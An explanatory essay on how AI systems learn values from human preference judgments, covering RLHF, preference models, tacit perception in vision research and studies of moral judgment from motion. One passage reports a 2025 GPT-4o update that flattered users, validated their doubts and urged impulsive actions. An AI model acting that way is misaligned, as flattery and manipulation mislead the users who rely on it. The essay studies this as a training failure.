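# Hidden perceptual and bodily processing in human judgment, and the learning of human values

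## What it means to learn values from human judgments

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly on human judgments. A person, usually a paid contractor called a rater or labeler, reads two replies to the same message and marks the better one. A program learns from many thousands of these choices to predict which replies people favor, and developers use its predictions to change how the chatbot answers. Raters can often tell which reply is better without being able to say why. Whether that affects the values the chatbot ends up with is an open question, and answering it requires both machine learning and the psychology of perception and emotion.

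Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a pair of replies that shows the difficulty. A user has to give a presentation tomorrow and is panicking. One reply promises that it will be fine, recommends practice and sleep, and adds "stop overthinking it". The other calls the situation stressful and the reaction normal, suggests one quick run-through, and tells the user to rest. Suppose a rater picks the second as kinder. If asked why, she may say "the tone", which only restates her choice. The opening sympathy may have decided it, or the reply's length (48 words against 24), or the "if you can" that softens its instructions. Or she may have winced slightly at "stop overthinking it" and forgotten the wince before she clicked. The dataset records only that she chose the second reply.

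### Learning from choices

Value learning means inferring what people want or think right from their words, choices or ratings, so that an AI system can act on it. It is one part of value alignment, a broader and less clearly defined subject. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment, when given, were diverse and often shallow. The review itself defines the term broadly, as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents of expressing abstract values and putting them into practice.

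Researchers turned to comparisons because people are bad at writing down their goals. For example, nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted a method for tasks where people can recognize good behavior but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video-game player, and asked which was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic similarly expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize. They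 mostly let their raters decide what "helpful" meant.

So the method's inventors were thinking from the start of judgments that people can't explain. A rater doesn't need to state her reasons if her choices, combined with everyone else's, still reflect them.

### The three steps of RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system to produce outputs that a preference model scores highly. The preference model, which many papers call a reward model, learns from human comparisons to score outputs by how much people would prefer them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out what became the standard method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They worked with about 40 contractors and started with GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of internet text.

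1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The team used rankings for 33,000 prompts to train the preference model.
3. The system answered another 31,000 prompts and the preference model scored each answer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the system toward answers with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

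People supply judgments only in the first two steps. In the third, the preference model replaces them, and anything it has missed about their judgments can be corrected only if the developers collect new comparisons, as Bai and colleagues did roughly every week. The method worked well by its own measure, with raters preferring the largest trained model's answers to GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues said they had fitted the system to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and did not claim to have captured "human values" in any broader sense.

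RLHF is now one of several training stages. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert places it beside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. AI models also supply many of the comparisons that people once made, though companies do not publish the proportions. Leading labs still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. According to Lambert, preference training now largely shapes style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Kindness in a reply to a panicking user belongs in this category.

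### The Bradley-Terry formula

A preference model gives each reply a single number, its score r. To connect scores with choices, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring reply A to reply B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, a lead of 2 about 0.88 and a lead of 3 about 0.95. Chess federations predict results from players' Elo ratings in much the same way.

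Training fits the preference model to the raters' choices. For each pair, the program computes a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the model to make the average penalty small. If the rater chose the kinder reply and the model scores it 1 point above the blunt one, the penalty is 0.31. If the model scores it 1 point below, the penalty is 1.31. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so a score by itself measures nothing absolute about a reply.

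The formula also makes assumptions about the rater. Christiano and colleagues describe the score as a latent factor that explains the person's judgments, and they allow for error by assuming a 10 percent chance that she answers at random. Any other influence on her choice must either be included in the score or be treated as noise. If 73 percent of raters choose A from a pair, all raters may lean mildly toward A, or 73 percent may strongly prefer A while the rest prefer the other option just as strongly. A model fitted to this pair alone scores A higher by 1 in both cases.

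### What a preference dataset keeps

A preference record usually consists of a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Raters often give more than this. The open dataset released with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has 40,476 samples by NVIDIA's count, each with scores and short written reasons from up to three people. But NVIDIA's program for loading the dataset for training, *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, passes on only the prompt and the two responses, labeled as preferred and rejected. Where the overall verdict was a tie, it enters the same response under both labels.

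| Source | What raters gave | What training used |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | A choice between clips, on average in 3–5 seconds, with "equal" and "cannot compare" as options | Choices and ties; no "cannot compare" pairs |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings; for evaluation, also a 1–7 quality score and yes/no flags such as "expresses moral judgment" | For the preference model, the rankings as pairs |
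| Bai and colleagues | A choice and its strength | The choice alone, without the weakest preferences |
| Wang and colleagues | Scores with written reasons | In NVIDIA's loader, the chosen and rejected responses |

The left-hand side of this table doesn't include what the rater noticed first, what she felt, or her rater state, meaning her mood, attention, fatigue or bodily condition when giving feedback, because none of these datasets has a field for them. It also matters that the rater is often not the user. The labelers in Ouyang and colleagues' study mostly judged answers to other people's prompts and had to guess what those people intended. A rater in that position might pick the kinder reply for a panicking user without feeling any panic herself.

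Agreement between raters gives a rough idea of how much unrecorded factors affect a label. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. At Anthropic, researchers and raters agreed on only about 63 percent of comparisons, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Some of that disagreement surely comes from carelessness and some from real differences in values. Some may come from processing that neither party could describe. A binary label does not distinguish between these causes.

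### Perception, feeling, body

Three kinds of processing might lie behind a label, and the evidence for each is different. Perceptual processing turns sensory input into recognizable things and events, so that a face looks frightened, a shove looks deliberate or a block of text looks forbidding. Affective processing produces feelings, such as warmth toward one reply or discomfort at the other. Embodied processing depends on the body's senses, movements and internal states, such as nausea or heartbeat. The categories overlap, and disgust at a photograph of a wound probably belongs in all three. Still, we learn little from an experiment in which bad moods lower people's ratings about whether their judgments depend on seeing.

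Any of this processing may be tacit, which means that it shapes a judgment but the person cannot observe or describe it. A feeling's influence can be tacit even when the person can report the feeling. For example, a rater may know that she feels sick without realizing that feeling sick has made her verdict harsher.

A prior is an assumption that a perceiver or learner uses to choose among explanations that fit the data. In the example of the panicking user, the rater's choice fits a preference for sympathy and a preference for long replies equally well, so a learner needs a prior to choose between them. Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed, because the data fit many solutions and only an extra assumption can pick one. More comparisons help if some of them pair a short, warm reply with a long, cold one. Otherwise a preference model may learn to score replies higher just for being long.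 Lambert lists verbosity among the biases that models can pick up from preference data, though he counts it among the easier ones to detect and correct. People also rely on priors, mostly without knowing it, as early computer vision researchers found when they tried to program sight.

### Why goodness feels simple

Yudkowsky (2016) gave an early statement of the worry about hidden processing in *Underestimating complexity of value because goodness feels like a simple property*, a one-paragraph page from Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment and mathematics now hosted on LessWrong. He argues that the brain computes how good something is and presents only the result, as a relatively simple quantity, so people take goodness itself for a simple property. It seems obvious to them that a universe full of tiny agents, each feeling maximum pleasure and nothing else, would be a bad version of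 happiness. They then expect an AI to learn the difference between good and bad happiness from a few examples, as it might learn to tell red objects from blue ones. Yudkowsky thinks the real boundary is far more "wiggly" and would take far more examples to learn.

According to Arbital's *Complexity of value*, there is no simple core to what people ought to do, so a system that behaves well on some problems may go wrong on a very different one.

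Yudkowsky offers his explanation as one potential reason and reports no experiment to support it. It also combines two claims, one of which could be true without the other. The first is that people can introspect on their verdicts but not on the processing that produces them. The second is about how much data a learner needs, and the situation has changed since 2016. A preference model today starts from a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and is then trained on tens of thousands of comparisons, far more than "a few examples". A machine can learn a good deal of a boundary this way even if the boundary is wiggly. The preference model of Bai and colleagues picked the better response in 86 percent of a set of test comparisons for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They cite a mean human score of 75 percent on the same test.

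The preference model's confident mistakes were all failures of honesty. In the worst, it strongly preferred a thorough, well-written and subtly wrong account of American presidential elections to a plain admission of not knowing. Raters had presumably rewarded thoroughness because thorough answers are usually right. The researchers suspect that the model got this example wrong because they had written it themselves, while the training data contained only responses from AI models.

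### The argument in four premises

One concern is that AI systems will get human values wrong because the evidence they learn from leaves out hidden processing. This conclusion depends on four premises.

1. **Judgments depend on processing that people cannot report.** Otherwise developers could ask raters for their reasons and train on the answers. The premise fails if the reasons people give are mostly accurate. It also fails if the hidden part is only preparatory, like the visual work of recognizing a knife, and people can put its result into words.
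2. **Text and feedback do not carry it.** A person can reveal by choosing what she cannot explain, and enough choices between warm and blunt replies may pin down how much warmth matters to her. RLHF is a bet that this happens. Where the bet pays off, people are as inarticulate as before and nothing of importance is missing from the data.
3. **The learner does not recover it by other means.** Photographs and video might fill the gap. So might priors that happen to resemble human ones, much as a reader pictures a whole room from two lines of description. A gap in the training data does no harm if the system can close it.
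4. **The resulting errors matter where people use the system.** A model that misjudges how disgusting a smell is may do no harm as a coding assistant. And some influences are better lost: if a headache made a rater harsh, a model that averages the headache away has come closer to her values.

The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be only about 41 percent. They are probably not independent, because a bodily influence that leaves no trace in anyone's words or choices is also hard for a learner to reconstruct.

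It can be hard to tell which premise applies, as a failure at OpenAI shows. In late April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because the formal tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but began to reverse it within days. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

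The episode is good evidence that users can get a worse model when ratings miss something testers sensed, but weaker evidence that the testers' judgment rested on anything they could not put into words. They did tell the company they were uneasy, and the company overruled them. Sycophancy is also fairly easy to name once someone has thought of it, and OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time before the launch. But its release process had no test for sycophancy, and it began adding one after the rollback.

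## The hidden assumptions in human vision and how machines acquired them

People recognize a cup on a table at once but cannot say how. Early AI researchers knew little more than anyone else about how their own vision worked, and they underestimated what a machine would need to do the same. Vision scientists have since identified some of the assumptions human sight depends on, and machines have learned many of them from data without anyone writing them down. Vision is therefore a useful comparison for human values, because machines learned much of what people had unknowingly left out.

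### The Summer Vision Project

In *The Summer Vision Project* (1966), the mathematician Seymour Papert asked MIT's AI group to use its summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system". He dated the memo July 7 and divided the tasks among eleven people. Their goal for July was a program that could analyze a picture of non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background. In August they would move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette pack with writing on it, and then to tools and cups. Eventually the program would name each object by matching it with a vocabulary of known objects.

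Papert allowed about eight weeks for work that took decades, though he didn't promise to solve vision in a single summer, as people often retell it. Leslie Lamport, one of the eleven and later a leading computer scientist, recalls in *Summer Vision Programs* that he did some programming for the project, and he considers the document that describes it of no technical interest. The *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) still described the group's vision research in detail.

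The plan contained an easily missed assumption in its call for a program to find connected regions with "constant" surface properties (the quotation marks are Papert's). A white mug looks evenly white to a person, but the side facing away from the window may send less light to a camera than a gray wall in the sun. A program that groups similar readings may then split the mug in two. Papert planned for shading, but listed it among the "elementary" surface properties. People discount shading before they are aware of seeing anything, so they can easily mistake the evenly white mug for the raw input.

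### Why an image fits many scenes

*Ill-posed problems and regularization analysis in early vision* (Poggio and Torre, 1984) described early vision as "inverse optics". Early vision is the stage that recovers features such as edges, depth and motion. Optics predicts the image a scene will produce, while vision has to work back from the image to the scene, and many scenes produce the same image. A small cup nearby and a large cup far away can have identical outlines. A gray patch in an image may be white paper in shadow or gray paper in bright light.

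Most problems of early vision are therefore ill-posed. Measuring the gray patch more carefully will not reveal which paper it is, because the missing information never reached the camera.

Poggio, Torre and Koch (1985), in *Computational vision and regularization theory*, reviewed a general remedy. Regularization picks, from the scenes that roughly fit the image, the one that best satisfies an extra assumption, for example that surfaces are smooth. In the notation of Poggio and Hurlbert (1984), in *Associative Learning of Standard Regularizing Operators in Early Vision*, the program looks for the scene z that makes this sum as small as possible:

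‖Az − y‖² + λ‖Pz‖²

Here y is the image data, and A is the operation that turns a scene into an image. The term ‖Az − y‖² measures how much the image that z would produce differs from the actual one. The term ‖Pz‖² measures how much z violates the assumption, and the number λ sets how much that violation counts.

Suppose a program has measured a depth of 2 meters at one point and 4 meters at another, but has no measurement for the point midway between them. Any depth m at the midpoint fits the data. If P measures the change in depth from each point to the next, the penalty is (m − 2)² + (4 − m)², which is smallest when m is 3. That depth is right if the points lie on a sloping table, but wrong if the near point is on a cup and the far point is on the wall behind it, because there is no surface at 3 meters.

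A programmer therefore has to know which assumption to build in and where it stops being true. In *Probabilistic Solution of Ill-Posed Problems in Computational Vision*, Marroquin, Mitter and Poggio (1987) discussed the limits of standard regularization and developed Bayesian methods as an alternative. A Bayesian method expresses the assumption as a statistical prior, which assigns a probability to each possible scene before the image arrives. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each scene's prior probability by the probability of the image given that scene, and selects the most probable scene.

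### Finding the priors in human vision

Human vision also has to choose among the scenes that could have produced an image, and psychologists can study how it chooses by showing people ambiguous images. A disc that is light at the top and dark at the bottom usually looks like a bump, and the same disc turned upside down looks like a dent. Either shape could produce the shading, depending on where the light comes from. People see the shape that fits light from above, and few realize they are making an assumption about the light.

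Experience can change this prior. Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Experience can change the "light-from-above" prior*, let people touch the shapes they were looking at, and made the shapes feel consistent with light from a different direction. Participants' interpretation of shading shifted to match, and the shift carried over to a different task. Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, extended the work from touch to visual feedback. People can check a visual judgment of shape against a fact by touching the surface to find out whether it bulges. It is harder to say whether moral judgments can be checked in a similar way.

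A prior about motion is easier to put into numbers. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, modeled an observer who works from two assumptions: measurements of motion are noisy, and slow motion is more common than fast motion. They represented the preference for slow motion as a bell curve centered on zero speed. If the noise also follows a bell curve, then for motion along a single line Bayes' rule reduces to:

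estimate = measured speed × s² / (s² + n²)

The number s is the spread of the prior and n is the spread of the noise, both as standard deviations. Take a prior with a spread of 5 and a measured speed of 10. If the noise is 1, the estimate is 10 × 25/26, or about 9.6. If the noise is 5, the estimate is 10 × 25/50, which is 5. The same measurement and the same prior give almost the full speed when the evidence is good, and half of it when the evidence is poor. (The ratio n²/s² does the work of λ in the regularization formula.)

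Low contrast weakens the evidence, so the model predicts that faint patterns will seem to move more slowly than bold ones. Earlier experiments had found this effect when people compared the speeds of two striped patterns. Weiss and colleagues mention that it may explain why drivers tend to speed up in fog, because the road seems to be passing more slowly than it is.

The model also predicts errors of direction. An observer who sees only a stretch of straight edge can measure its motion at right angles to the edge but not along it, so each edge of a moving shape is compatible with many motions of the whole. The edges of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so even together they give weak evidence about its direction. When such a rhombus moves horizontally, people see the motion correctly at high contrast but see it as diagonal at low contrast, because a slower diagonal motion fits the weak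 evidence nearly as well. Weiss and colleagues showed three people a series of faint rhombuses, from thin to fat, and had them indicate the direction with a mouse. The errors shrank as the shapes got fatter, much as the model predicted. The researchers had adjusted one number in the model by hand to fit the data, but no value of that number would have made the model predict greater accuracy for thin rhombuses than for fat ones.

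They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior, and their model did not match the striped-pattern results in detail. Stocker and Simoncelli, in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, later inferred the shape of the prior from each person's answers in a speed-comparison task instead of assuming it, and the fitted model described every participant's data accurately. The slow-motion explanation still has a rival, which holds that people have learned how speed and contrast go together in natural images and have no general expectation that things move slowly.

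For value learning, the method may matter more than the outcome of that dispute. The participants reported which pattern seemed faster or which way a shape seemed to go, without having to describe a prior. The researchers reconstructed one from their choices, which supports the hope behind RLHF that choices can reveal what people cannot explain. But the researchers deliberately used faint images. With a noise of 1, the prior changes the estimate by only 0.4, so someone who had collected thousands of judgments of clear patterns could easily have missed it. A preference dataset has the same weakness if few of its comparisons vary sympathy and length independently.

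### Learning the assumptions from examples

Poggio and Torre's approach required someone to identify each assumption and express it mathematically. In 1984 Poggio and Hurlbert showed that this was not always necessary. For the standard kind of regularization, the best scene is a fixed linear transformation of the image data, z = Sy. Given enough examples of image data paired with the correct scenes, a program can calculate S directly, using a matrix operation called the pseudoinverse. S then contains the smoothness assumption, although nobody has stated it.

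The proof covered only linear problems, and somebody still had to supply the correct answers. Neural networks later handled nonlinear problems, and labeled photographs supplied answers in bulk. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet competition, the network's five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

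Nobody programmed the network with rules about where light comes from or how surfaces usually curve, though its designers did build in other assumptions. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, which makes sense only if a cat's ear looks much the same in one corner as in another. But the network could learn most of what it needed from the photographs, because they record a world in which light usually comes from above. A learner can pick up an assumption about the world this way without learning anything about the people who make the same assumption.

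Networks with very different designs, tasks and training data also learn some of the same ways of sorting natural images. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of dimensions along which networks sort these images, and found that the dimensions the networks shared were also the ones that best matched human brain activity in scans. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions made little difference to how closely it resembled the brain. This is good evidence that natural images themselves lead learners to some of the distinctions that human vision makes.

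Machines do not necessarily process images as people do. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* reports that networks of many designs and sizes can match human judgments of shapes well, but the layer with the best match varies markedly between networks. *MAME*, which used human feedback to look for images that differ physically but look the same, found that people and models aligned well on high-level features but less well on low-level processing. One suggested reason is that the first filters of ResNet50, a widely used network, do not pick up gradual changes in brightness across the image.

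The best-known mismatch of the 2010s concerned texture. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combined the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly answered "cat", while standard networks mostly answered "elephant". The networks relied more on shape after training on pictures whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings. Robbins, in *AI's vision problem*, traces such errors to what the networks were trained to do. A network that only has to produce the right label can use any pattern that leads to it, without learning how cats and elephants are related to each other or to anything else.

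### The odd one out

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), a later study from Google DeepMind, measured representational alignment. This is the degree to which two systems treat the same things as similar or different. The study used a task from cognitive science in which a person sees three images and picks the one that does not belong. The choice reveals which two the person considers most alike. A vision model can take the same test because it turns each image into a long list of numbers, in effect a point in space. The two images whose points are most similar form the pair, and the third is the odd one out.

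Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of choosing the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish. Most vision models picked the cat, because they gave more weight to surface features such as texture and background color. One standard model represented lizards as close to plants and fruit for similar reasons. These models could often name the animals correctly, but they had not learned how people group them.

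The team could not simply retrain the models on human answers. Cognitive scientists had collected millions of odd-one-out judgments in a dataset called THINGS, but these covered too few images. A large model would have memorized the images and lost other skills. The researchers used three steps instead:

1. They took a strong vision model, left it unchanged, and trained a small adapter on top of it to reproduce the human judgments in THINGS. This "teacher" agreed with people on 61.7 percent of test triplets, where disagreement among people themselves capped the possible score at about 66.7 percent.
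2. They had the teacher judge millions of new triplets drawn from about a million ImageNet photographs. Two images in each triplet came from one group of similar things and the third from a different group. The team recorded how probable the teacher found each answer as well as its top choice.
3. They trained other vision models, the "students", to match those probabilities.

To test the student models, the researchers collected fresh judgments from 473 people, according to the 2024 preprint by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues. Some triplets mixed broadly different things, some contained closely related things, and some crossed a category boundary. Each score below is the percentage of triplets on which a model gave the majority's answer. Guessing would score 33 percent.

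| Triplets | Models before training | Models after training | One person compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Things within one category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Across a category boundary | 70–94 | 93–94 | 89 |

The original models did well at category boundaries, which is what classifiers learn to find, but the weakest was barely better than chance on broad differences. After training, every model predicted the majority's answer on the broad-difference triplets more often than a typical participant did. This is possible because participants disagree, while the model only has to match the most popular answer.

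After training, the models also tended to be unsure where people hesitated. On the broad triplets, the rank correlation between the models' uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5. Hesitation can evidently contain information about a judgment, but the preference datasets described earlier do not record it.

The adapter in step 1 is the most informative part of the experiment on the question of missing data, because it could stretch, rotate and shift the model's existing arrangement of points but could not extract anything new from an image. Since it made the model's judgments much more human, the original model must already have registered most of the relevant differences but given them the wrong weight. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) had reported a similar improvement from a linear adjustment of this kind. So a learner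 can have the information it needs and still group things in ways that people find strange, and human judgments about a modest set of examples can correct much of this.

The correction also made the models better at classifying images. Their ability to learn a category from a single photograph improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Their accuracy on a set of natural photographs that machines often misclassify rose by as much as 9.5 percentage points. Human ways of grouping things apparently contain useful knowledge about the world, and other researchers have proposed using them to help machines learn values.

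Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both did about as well as the better vision models before training, or slightly better, but clearly worse than the students after training. Newer models have replaced these two and may do better. The repair is limited because it gives each pair of images one fixed similarity, whereas Robbins points out that people judge similarity differently depending on the occasion. For example, they group a mug with other drinking vessels when filling a cupboard, but with anything of the right size when packing a moving box. People from different cultures may also group things differently, and a model that copies human judgments will copy the mistakes in them.

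### ARC-AGI-3

The fastest recent progress has come on a test whose designers wrote down the human assumptions it depends on. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a set of small puzzle games played on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the goal by trying things, and reach it in as few moves as they can. The games rely on what psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist when something hides them, a closed shape has an inside and an outside, things fall and bounce, and some things move on purpose. The designers excluded anything a player would have to learn from a particular culture, including letters, numbers, pictures of keys and the use of green to mean "go". According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on an earlier contest, children typically acquire core knowledge before age four.

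Human testers could solve every game. In March 2026, the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent. The score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people, so it is not the share of games solved.

Scores then rose within months, partly because of changes to the test setup. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results for its model GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that let it keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and condense long histories. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup.

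On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 percent on one adapted to preserve its reasoning. It needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100 percent, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. That score also came from an adapted setup. On the standard one, the model scored 70.3 percent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

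Outside teams have made progress too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent, according to the December 4 results. The best score in the contest on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03 percent to 91.25 percent in a year. All the winning programs are open source and can run offline.

GPT-6 Astra's two September scores show why it is risky to read too much into a failure. The model had the same training in both runs and presumably knew as much about objects and goals, yet its score differed by 37 points depending on what it could remember. Someone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that it lacked some assumption every four-year-old has. The high scores are also limited evidence about vision. The designers made the games turn-based to test reasoning rather than perception, and a grid of colored cells contains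 none of the shadows and textures that defeated earlier programs.

It is also unclear how the models acquired these assumptions. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that leading models had trained on many puzzles like those in the two earlier versions of its test. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number-to-color code correctly, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. A developer can have a model generate millions of such puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. This process requires a program that can recognize a correct solution.

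## Moral judgments made from what people see

No program can check whether a shove was wrong the way it can check the solution to a puzzle, but people judge shoves quickly. When they watch one happen, vision supplies most of the facts. The viewer sees that two people touched, that one made the other fall, and perhaps that he meant to. Anything the visual system works out before the viewer thinks about blame is tacit processing, and a learner that receives only the viewer's verdict has to work it out for itself.

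Most studies of moral judgment use vignettes, short written stories that tell the reader what someone did and thought, so they cannot measure how much vision determines the judgment. In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) used moving images instead. In an early draft, they compare reading a vignette to working out a ball's path with pen and paper rather than trying to catch it.

### From motion to cause

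In the simplest demonstration of perceived causation, a disc slides across a screen and stops beside a second disc, which then moves off. People see the first disc launch the second, though nothing on the screen pushes anything. *Visual routines for detecting causal interactions are tuned to motion direction* describes evidence that vision itself produces this impression. After people watch launches for a while, they report fewer of them in later displays, but only in the part of the retina where the earlier launches appeared. A change in how people reason about collisions would presumably not depend on where they were looking.

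De Freitas and Alvarez (2018) tested whether an illusion of causation can change moral judgments. People watched an ambiguous car collision that injured someone, and the researchers made the collision look more or less causal by altering details irrelevant to the task. Moral judgments shifted with the apparent causation. Changing the timing of those details by milliseconds affected the result, and the effect disappeared when the researchers interfered with motion processing. Participants were unaware of the influence.

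In De Freitas and Alvarez's experiments, vision supplied the information about causation, but the participants already knew that a person had been hurt and that hurting people is bad. The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than the one in their title, that the visual system provides all the information people need to judge events like these.

Other features of motion may also affect moral judgment. In *Moral Kinematics*, Iliev, Sachdeva and Medin (2012) used abstract videos to study features such as distance, contact and velocity. On their theory, an attacker who travels farther to reach a victim looks morally worse. They also discuss earlier findings that people assign more blame for harm done with personal force. Strangling someone, for example, involves far more personal force than flipping a switch that sends a moving trolley toward them.

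### From effort to intention

Sosa and colleagues doubt that people make moral judgments directly from such features. They think people judge an attacker more harshly for a long run because it shows how much he wanted to do harm.

Their model assumes that people think of one another as weighing rewards against costs. In the draft's notation, the utility of reaching state s by taking action a is:

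U(s, a) = R(s) − C(a)

R is the reward and C is the cost, which the model limits to physical effort. Suppose one attacker uses 2 units of effort to push a victim into a fire and another uses 10. A rational agent would not use more effort than it expected the reward to be worth, so an observer can infer that the harm was worth at least 2 to the first attacker and at least 10 to the second. The observer then judges each attacker in proportion to the inferred reward. Only effort that serves the harm counts, so running around in circles first does not make an attacker look worse. The published model also includes what the attacker's action contributed to causing the outcome.

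The researchers tested the model with short animations made in a physics program. The characters are a blue agent, a green "patient" and a red fireball. The patient cannot see the fireball and burns on contact with it, while the agent can see it and is immune. For example, the agent might push the patient into the fireball, or the fireball into the patient.

According to the analysis published by the Causality in Cognition Lab, the Stanford group that ran the study, 46 people in the first experiment saw 11 pairs of clips and said which agent in each pair had behaved worse. They picked the agent who had put in more effort 79 percent of the time. For one pair, though, only 26 percent did so, and Iliev and colleagues had found almost the same reversal.

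In the second experiment, 42 people rated the agent's effort in 17 clips and another 41 made moral judgments of the same clips. The researchers then compared several ways of predicting the moral judgments.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the average moral judgment | Participants it fitted best |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.90 | 11 |
| Causal role | 0.80 | 2 |
| Effort and causal role | 0.91 | 9 |
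| Eight visual features | 0.97 | 18 |

The visual features, such as the distance traveled and whether the agent touched the patient, fitted the moral judgments best. But a prediction from eight features has more numbers to adjust, which makes a close fit easier. When the researchers tested the predictions on ratings left out of the fitting, the features predicted about as well as the combination of effort and causal role. One crude feature, whether the agent moved at all, correlated at 0.92 with the moral judgments, slightly better than effort did. In this set of clips, then, a viewer who condemned agents for moving would have given ratings similar to those of a viewer who inferred what the agents wanted.

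The third experiment supported inference more clearly. It had 233 participants, 24 of whom failed an attention check. Separate groups rated effort, causation, responsibility and badness. Effort and causation together predicted responsibility better than the visual features did, by about three standard errors of the difference.

The effort values in these comparisons came from other participants' ratings, as did the causation values in the third experiment. The model's own physical estimate of effort correlated at only 0.72 with the moral judgments in the second experiment. The study is therefore good evidence that people base their moral judgments of an image on how much effort and causation they see in it, but weaker evidence about how they infer effort from the image.

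Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that the weight people give to what someone was thinking and to what happened as a result varies across judgments of wrongness, blame, punishment, praise and character. So two people who see the same shove in the same way can still give different answers if one is asked whether it was wrong and the other how severely to punish it.

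### Slow motion

Courts and sports officials often judge intent from slow-motion video. John Lewis, convicted of fatally shooting a police officer in a Philadelphia doughnut shop, argued on appeal that repeated slow-motion replay had made a reflex look intentional. The court rejected the argument.

*Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using real surveillance footage of a murder and broadcast replays of violent contact in American football. People who watched in slow motion were more likely to see the act as intentional, partly because the actor seemed to have more time. Viewers rated how long the gunman had to assess the situation before firing on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 55 at regular speed and 69 in slow motion, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64*.

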